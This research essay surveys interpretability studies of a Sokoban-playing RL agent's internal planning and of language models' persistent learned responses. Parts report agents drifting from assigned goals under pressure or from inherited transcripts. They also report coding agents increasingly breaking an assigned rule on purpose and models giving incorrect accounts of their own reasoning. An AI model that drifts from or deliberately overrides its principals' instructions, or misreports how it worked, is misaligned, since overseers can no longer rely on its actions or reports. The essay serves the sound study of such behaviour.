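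Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should do better with more time, so they made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps before playing. Performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. The picture stayed the same during the wait, so a fixed response to it would not have improved. However, the experiment could not show what the network did with the extra time.

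### Reading the plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues trained an agent of this design and used linear probes to look for predictions of whether the agent would later step onto each square, and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off that square, and which way. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. The probes did far better than baseline probes trained on the raw observation, whereas the same comparison in Craftax had shown no difference.

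Together, the predictions for all the squares form routes from boxes to targets that extend many moves ahead. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar probe on their own copy of the agent, and it predicted over 90% of box pushes 50 moves in advance.

Bush and colleagues then watched the agent's plans form tick by tick. The agent extended routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once, and revised them. In one level it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked its way to another box and target, but within a few ticks it had switched to a longer route. In other levels it planned to put two boxes on the same target, then reassigned one of them. When a wall was added across a planned route, the agent found another way round. The researchers built these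 levels to make such revisions visible, so the examples show that the agent can revise a plan but not how often it does.

### How the network extends a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that 59 of the network's 96 channels hold the plan directly, so probes are not necessary to read it. In a channel for "right", for example, a high activation on a square means that a box on that square will go right.

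Suppose a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 5 of the same row. The agent has to push the box right from columns 2, 3 and 4. In simplified form, the network does this as follows:

- Filters that respond to boxes switch on the "right" channel at column 2, and filters that respond to targets switch it on at column 4.
- Other filters copy an activation to the next square, forwards from column 2 and backwards from column 4, so the two ends meet at column 3.

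The filters that extend a path straight ahead have larger weights than those that turn it, so a path tends to run straight until something blocks it. Walls contribute negative values. The copying filters spread these back along the path and erase its last few squares, which allows a different turn to replace them. To test this, the researchers forced the negative values to be positive. In cases where the neighbouring part of the plan would otherwise have collapsed, it then survived 85% of the time in the channels for distant moves and 49% of the time in the channels for the next few moves. In one level, the altered plan ran straight through a wall.

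If a box has two possible routes, the routes suppress each other until only the stronger one is left. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks they had trained separately.

It is less obvious that this counts as search, which has to compare plans by how well they meet a goal. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that it did not. They could find no value attached to each plan, and the thinking time a level needed bore little relation to how many positions an A* search had to examine. A year later, after finding the competition between routes, they described the strength of a path as similar to a stored value. They now call the agent a mesa-optimiser, the AI safety term for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

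The network generates routes, rejects impossible ones and selects among the rest, so the later view seems right. But it compares routes crudely. The researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes to one target, 13 and 7 squares long, each with two squares missing. It chose the longer route, but chose the shorter one when the longer route had three squares missing instead of two. The agent normally prefers short routes because they join up sooner. The strength of a path does not reflect its length, although the agent lost 0.1 points for every move in training.

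### Buying time by pacing

If plans grow a little with each tick, an agent that must move at once may act on an unfinished plan. Bush and colleagues tested this with levels where the agent starts next to a box, which is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns a reward but blocks the corridor. For corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra steps of thinking time to solve at least half of the levels, as expected if a route has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first move.

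Thinking time helps in ordinary levels too, though not always. In the 2024 study, six extra thinking steps let the agent solve 6.9% of medium-difficulty levels that it had previously failed, but made it fail 2.2% that it had previously solved. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, it had been placing its first box about four moves too early.

The agent also sometimes gains computing time by walking in a small loop near the start of a level, touching no box and returning to where it began. Because its activations carry over between moves, each extra move gives it three more ticks. A four-move loop lowers its score by 0.4 points, while failing the level forfeits at least the 10 points for finishing it.

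Taufeeque and colleagues have good evidence that most of the loops serve this purpose. Making the agent wait for six steps removed about 75% of the loops in the first five moves. When they replaced a loop with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed its original path for at least the next 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the agent with an option to wait that carried a smaller penalty than moving, and waiting replaced many of the loops.

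The plans fit this explanation. The researchers scored how well the decoded plan matched the agent's later pushes, with 100% for a perfect match. The average score was 51% at the start of a loop and 68% at the same point in other levels. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and 0.60 otherwise.

It is unclear what sets off the pacing. A probe could barely detect from the activations whether the agent was in a loop. The agent may have learned to pace whenever its plan is incomplete, without comparing pacing with other actions. Pacing would then be close to a contextual drive whose cue is inside the network, and it could be useful for any goal that takes time to plan for.

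### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues changed the agent's plan to test whether it controls behaviour. They made 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally chose the short one. At each step, the researchers added a vector meaning "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had made that move. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar size.

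| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | With random vectors | Box goes the long way | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, and the network worked out the rest. Decoded plans from some of these levels also show the new route, so the edit changed the plan, not just the next move.

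Results were more mixed on harder levels. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect boxes in one chosen new direction in difficult standard levels, and succeeded 49% of the time. The edits tended to fail when the push would have left the box stuck, for example against a wall it would later have to leave. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success, the rate was 82.5%. A year later, editing the path channels directly raised this to 86.3% for the box channels.

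When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. In one nearly empty level, it made four pushes along the imposed route, then took a shorter route to the target as soon as the edits ended.

A working search should behave this way if someone changes its plan but leaves the puzzle the same. However, Taufeeque and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation for both the blocked pushes and the abandoned plans. They edited only one square at a time, so the activations for the other squares still conflicted with the edit, and this may have made the network malfunction.

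### Moves that the plan may not explain

A contextual drive in this agent would be a tendency to make a move in response to a cue when that move is not in its plan. In the examples that Bush and colleagues decoded, the bad early push in the corridor levels was already part of the plan, although an agent with a simple response to a box beside a target would make the same push. This agent followed its new plan too soon, whereas hurried people in Hardwick's experiment fell back on an old response before the new one was ready.

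The beginning of the network's search is hard to distinguish from a reflex, because the network has not yet compared anything. For example, a box next to a target needs a path of only one square, and the filters that start paths can probably produce that path without extending it.

Habit-like drives might also be found in the 37 channels that do not hold the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what groups of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current picture. The solve rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels, by 41.3% for a random 37 of those, and by 10.5% for the 37 others. The network therefore relies mainly on the path channels for memory between steps. But a contextual drive may need only the current picture, and this procedure left responses to the current picture intact, so the small drop is weak evidence against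 drives in the other 37. The researchers could not interpret 21 of these channels, and they think the 37 include some rules of thumb for choosing moves.

Some of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained. Moving the agent or an obstacle by one square can change which plan the agent chooses, with no apparent benefit. In one level, the agent puts a box on a target, takes it off, puts a different box there, and repeats this indefinitely. A strong drive to fill the nearest target could cause this. So could two plans made independently of each other, which is closer to the researchers' interpretation.

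The agent can also stick to a plan that is out of date. Bush and colleagues show five levels in which they removed a wall to open a shorter route. The agent switched to the shorter route in three levels and kept to the old one in two. They suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching. This resembles Balleine and Dezfouli's idea that a practised sequence runs without a check on each step, except that the agent had made this plan only moments earlier.

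None of these studies reports a direct test for cue-driven moves that contradict the plan. Such a test would compare each move with the plan decoded just before it, exclude moves made while the plan was still changing, and check whether particular things the agent sees predict the remaining mismatches. The network suits this test because its next move appears in four channels just before the output, and editing those channels changed the move 99.7% of the time. Researchers could trace which signals reach these four channels from outside the path channels.

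### Why a new route is not a new goal

The research update *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* notes that retargeting depends on finding the parts of a network that set the goal of its search. In the Sokoban network, no single part seems to do this. The goal of getting boxes onto targets is built into the filters that start a path at anything that looks like a target and the signals that stop a path when it arrives. It may also be built into whatever prevents pushes that leave a box stuck.

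Other parts could serve many goals. The copying filters reflect how boxes move: a box pushed right moves one square to the right, whatever the agent's goal. The network therefore contains some of the reusable machinery Wentworth hoped for and some of the goal-specific machinery Shah expected.

Even the reusable parts are tuned to small boards. A path's activation fades as the path gets longer, and the agent fails in winding levels bigger than 15 by 15. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the network solved winding levels up to 25 by 25, but larger multiples could trap it in bad plans. As a made-up example of the fading, if each square keeps 80% of the strength of the one before, about 1% is left after 20 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 80% to 96%, and about 44% would be left.

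The search does take the positions of the targets as an input, since they differ from level to level. If someone made the network represent an ordinary square as a target, the agent might push a box there, much as editing channel 55 sent the mouse to new squares. That would change where the agent pushes boxes, but its goal would still be to put them on targets.

If the new goal were instead to put the boxes in the corners, the agent would have to make pushes that training gave it good reason to avoid, because a box in a corner with no target usually meant a lost level. If the goal were to leave the boxes alone and stand on a chosen square, the network would probably still plan routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues found that it did so even on boards with no player, where no plan could be carried out. The presence of boxes and targets seems to be enough to start the planning, which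 makes the planning itself a kind of response to a cue.

Every level had the same aim, so training did not reward greater flexibility. A better test of retargeting would be to train the same design on boards where a signal indicates one of several aims, such as filling targets, filling corners or reaching a square. Researchers could then overwrite the network's record of that signal, if it has one, and check whether the search follows the new aim and whether the agent still pushes boxes onto targets that no longer matter.

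## Language models whose learned responses persist under a new instruction

People usually give a language model a new goal by writing an instruction. This is a weaker intervention than editing a search, because the instruction is only one part of the text the model reads. If a familiar response continues under a new instruction, it could be a habit from training, but the model could also be misreading the instruction, giving other text more weight, imitating recent text or deliberately choosing not to comply.

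Starting a new conversation is a useful first check on whether a response comes from training or from earlier text. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that it removes the effects of the earlier text and leaves what training put into the weights. Training alone cannot explain a response that appears only late in a long conversation. If the response appears in the first reply, the model had no earlier replies to imitate.

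### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best evidence that a language model can plan internally comes from a study of how one writes verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The researchers approximated part of the network with 30 million "features", each meant to respond to a single concept, and traced how these features affect each other and the next token. They then checked their explanations by changing features in the original network.

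In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features influenced the last word of that line and some words before it. For example, they promoted "like", which set up a comparison with a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed these features at the line break, the model wrote a different lead-in that suited "habit". Changing the features anywhere else in the text had no effect.

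The researchers also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. As with the edits to the Sokoban agent's plan, they changed an intermediate target and the network generated the steps to reach it. But the new lines often failed to rhyme, which was the purpose of the original plan. For instance, the model followed a line ending in "light" with one ending in "green".

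This meets only part of the definition of search. The model has candidate words and writes towards one of them, but the experiments do not show that it predicts how each line would turn out and compares them. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan. Their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

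Other models may not plan this way. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes planning circuits that parallel those in Haiku. However, Ma and Rui tested three families of models in *Where's the Plan?* and found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on information about the coming rhyme when writing, although they could read that information at the line break in all three families.

### A default response of declining to answer

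Claude 3.5 Haiku also has a learned response that looks more like a contextual drive. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, using his name as an unfamiliar one, the model apologised and said it could not find a record of him. Features that promote this kind of reply are active by default when a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them, so the model answers "basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan.

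Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty. Lindsey and colleagues demonstrate these effects on individual prompts and give no overall success rate. The mechanism they found is probably incomplete, because the edits had to be very strong compared with normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to stop the model from answering about Jordan.

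The model's guess about Batkin resembles the rats' old habit, which returned when researchers disrupted the newer one. A language model learns to continue text plausibly before its developer trains it as an assistant. Outside the assistant format, Haiku completed an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball". Assistant training seems to have added a response that suppresses this guessing without removing it.

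A model can also answer a question without having the relevant fact, apparently because it recognises a name in the question. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them, Haiku declined to answer.

These experiments changed features rather than goals, so they do not show how a new instruction affects the default. The one small hint is that the model replied with two sentences when asked for a one-word answer about Batkin. It could have been following a habit or have judged that one word would mislead the user. Asking it to reply "unknown" if it did not know would help separate these explanations.

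### Agents that drift from an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether language models keep to an assigned goal over a long task. Each model managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions to either maximise profits or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In one version, the model received emails and news articles meant to push it towards the opposite goal. In another, it was instructed to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions.

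The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no earlier phase:

drift = share of budget invested according to the goal in the baseline − the same share in the test

If an agent invests 80% of its budget according to the goal in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift is 0.2. A preference the agent learned in training affects both runs and largely cancels out, so the score mainly measures the effect of the added text.

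Under pressure to abandon profit, the four models had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them that profit was their only goal greatly reduced the drift, so an unclear instruction explains much of it. Switching goals was harder for the models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when given a new goal after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made investments that counted as drift in 240 runs, some of which included 64 steps of pursuing profit.

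The agents failed to sell their old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones. In the human devaluation test, doing nothing could look like self-control, but here it counted as failure. An agent that keeps its old shares may have a persistent drive, or it may have left out a step.

It is also doubtful that the worst-performing agents still had the right goal. When the researchers asked the agents for their goal at the end of the hardest version, GPT-4o mini gave one that differed from its instructions in most runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. People in the remapping task, by contrast, knew the new rule when their old responses returned. GPT-4o mini may instead have lost track of its goal, although it could also have inferred the stated goal from its own recent trades.

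To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the earlier phase with a single repeated token of the same total length. Drift was much lower, so distance from the instruction was not the main problem. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents copy patterns in their own past behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copied gibberish would also fail to trade, and would therefore receive a high drift score without pursuing the old goal.

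### Drift in newer agents

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the original pressure test with several newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted in 30 steps.

Many models drifted when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Models that write out their reasoning before acting resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini did so consistently. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

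The transcript affected the models' behavior, since the same models had followed the same goal without it. But they could have treated GPT-4o mini's choices as evidence of what the user wanted, rather than merely copying them. Some of the drift also came from misunderstanding. GPT-5 mini drifted when the instructions did not say that the goal applied to shares the fund already held, and stopped when they did.

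After a longer version in which the goal changed, most models that took over from GPT-4o mini recognised the current goal. They invested new money correctly but kept the old shares, even though the instructions also applied to those shares. An agent that can state its goal correctly may therefore still not carry it out.

Menon and colleagues came closest to imposing a target when they let a model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its original instruction to make reducing emissions the goal. No separate message announced the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the version of Sonnet that reasons first usually succeeded. A model may have failed because it did not detect the change, or because it detected the change and pursued profit anyway. Asking it to state the current instruction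 before each trade would help distinguish these explanations, although the question might itself prompt the model to switch.

Recovery also depended on the setting. Most models recovered from the inherited drift when the task was to order patients in an emergency room. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less likely to cause confusion than managing a fund.

### Copying earlier actions

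If an agent imitates its recent text, changing the wording should change its behaviour even when the meaning stays the same. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tests this on small language models that had just made a failed call to a software tool. Shortening the error message to a bare category had no clear effect on whether they repeated the call. Including the failed call in the message raised the log-probability of repeating it by 0.71, roughly doubling its probability. The extra copy gave the agent no new reason to try again, so the increase is good evidence for imitation, at least in small models.

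In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) tested larger models on scheduling tasks with three interchangeable groups of tools. Only one group worked reliably at a time, and the working group changed without warning. Some agents settled into a routine and kept using tools that had stopped working. Ye then added an instruction to reuse the last successful tool and to switch after a failure. The table shows how often agents failed to call any working tool after the working group changed to one that had never worked before.

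| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 52% |

The instruction stopped the routine in the two models that score higher on general tests but had little effect on the other two. Those two may have been unable to override the routine, or may have followed the instruction poorly for another reason. Giving them the same instruction at the start of a new session, before any routine had formed, would help distinguish these explanations.

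### Breaking an instruction on purpose

An agent can also understand an instruction and decide not to follow it. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming requests and a rule to follow throughout. In one test, the rule was to save time by skipping a security check, but the code contained comments in favor of security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth request. Another language model checked for explicit plans to break the rule and found the same rise from 0% to 100%. Agents told to put security first mostly kept to their rule.

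This looks like a deliberate choice that draws on values from training. It may still depend on a cue, since security came up repeatedly in the comments. But a response that includes a plan and a reason is closer to the broad shards that Turner described than to a contextual drive.

In a related test, agents had to put passwords directly into the code. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke this rule even without comments arguing against it. The second model detected no matching rise in planned violations, which a count of violations alone would not have shown. Saebo and colleagues suggest that these agents failed to carry out the rule rather than planned to break it.

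### Familiar problems with a changed condition

Models can answer a familiar problem instead of the one they were given, often with no earlier conversation to imitate. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles to create 164 new ones. In the Fibonacci puzzle, for example, the solver counts rabbits as they breed. The altered version began with a permanently infertile pair, so the number should never change. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the usual growing sequence.

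To exclude misreadings, the researchers calculated a second score from only those attempts in which the model had recognised the changed condition:

score = correct attempts that recognised the condition / all attempts that recognised the condition

The table shows results for the 80 puzzles, with and without extended reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning | Recognised the condition | Correct when recognised |
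|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | No | 84% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 96% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 89% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 94% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 94% | 69% |

With extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B recognised the condition more often but used it correctly about half as often. Extra time had helped people in the remapping task, but extra reasoning could lead a model back to the familiar solution. Cutting Qwen's reasoning short raised its score on altered competition problems from 33% to 54%, but lowered it on the originals from 75% to 31%.

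The filter does not remove every misreading. Another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of reasoning to judge whether the model had recognized the condition, and a model can repeat a condition without correctly inferring what follows from it.

A model may also revert on purpose, because people sometimes mistype famous problems. In some attempts, models wrote that the changed condition was probably a typo. Jang and colleagues tested this explanation by adding hints that the problem contained no typos. Qwen's score on the altered competition problems rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the hint. Suspected typos may therefore explain some of the failures, but Qwen often reverted even with a hint.

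A model's written explanation of a response is not conclusive evidence of its cause either. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the school method of carrying the 1. It had actually estimated the sum and worked out the last digit along separate internal paths. A model that blames a typing error might likewise be giving a plausible but incorrect explanation of its response.

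### Whether newer models still revert

Newer models still revert to familiar solutions when they answer without extended reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and on versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which can be explained just by counting the days.

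The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly. Of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from treating the riddle as if it still had a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception and usually took the altered riddles literally.

To test whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. General difficulty with reading would not produce this pattern. This pattern is some of the best evidence that a response learned in training interferes, although the researchers measured memory rather than manipulating it. They also did not check separately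 whether the models had noticed the change, as Jang and colleagues tried to do.

As with the Heist agent's keys, the response may be a sensible guess, because almost everything that looks like a riddle has a trick. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still fail to check whether the question they were given has one. Testing a model after telling it that there may be no trick would show how much of the problem comes from that expectation.

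Reversion also occurs outside riddles. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a version of the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant chooses whether to switch doors. Several models recommended switching, which is right in the classic problem but not in this version. *MedEinst* (2026) reports that when researchers altered medical cases so that the familiar diagnosis was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave that diagnosis at a rate of 60.9%. Larger models were not generally more resistant to this error.

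More recent results show clear progress on a related task, recognising that a problem is impossible. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs solvable problems with flawed versions, and finds that a model can notice the flaw and still report a solution. On 30 pairs, Claude Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in 15 and worse in none at recognising the flaw. When the researchers warned five models about possible flaws, the models solved the sound version and rejected the flawed one in 39 of 45 cases. Recognising an impossible problem differs from resisting a memorised solution, so these results do not show that reversion has disappeared.

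### A devaluation test for language models

Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment that could identify a habit more directly, but have not run it. Two identical copies of an agent learn to respond to cues for a reward, but one trains for much longer than the other, which trains only briefly. The experimenter then makes the reward worthless, for example by telling both copies that it is, and tests them without feedback.

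If long training creates a habit, only the copy trained longer should keep responding after the announcement. That copy should still be able to say which response leads to which reward, which would be evidence that it hasn't simply lost this knowledge. Starting the test in a new conversation would rule out imitation of earlier replies. If the agent were deliberately ignoring the announcement, both copies would probably keep responding, unless longer training had also changed what the agent chose to do.

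Unlike rats, language models are trained on text about habits, so an agent might keep responding because that text describes well-practised people doing so. Schulz and Scheuber address this by adding a copy of the agent that is given only a description of the long training. If that copy behaves the same way, practice is not needed to explain the result.

The most informative test would be to silence the connection from the cue to the response inside the trained agent. The case for a habit would be strong if the agent then took into account that the reward was worthless, as the overtrained mice did when researchers silenced part of their striatum. But researchers may not always be able to silence a habit on its own, as the Heist agent's shared channels suggest.
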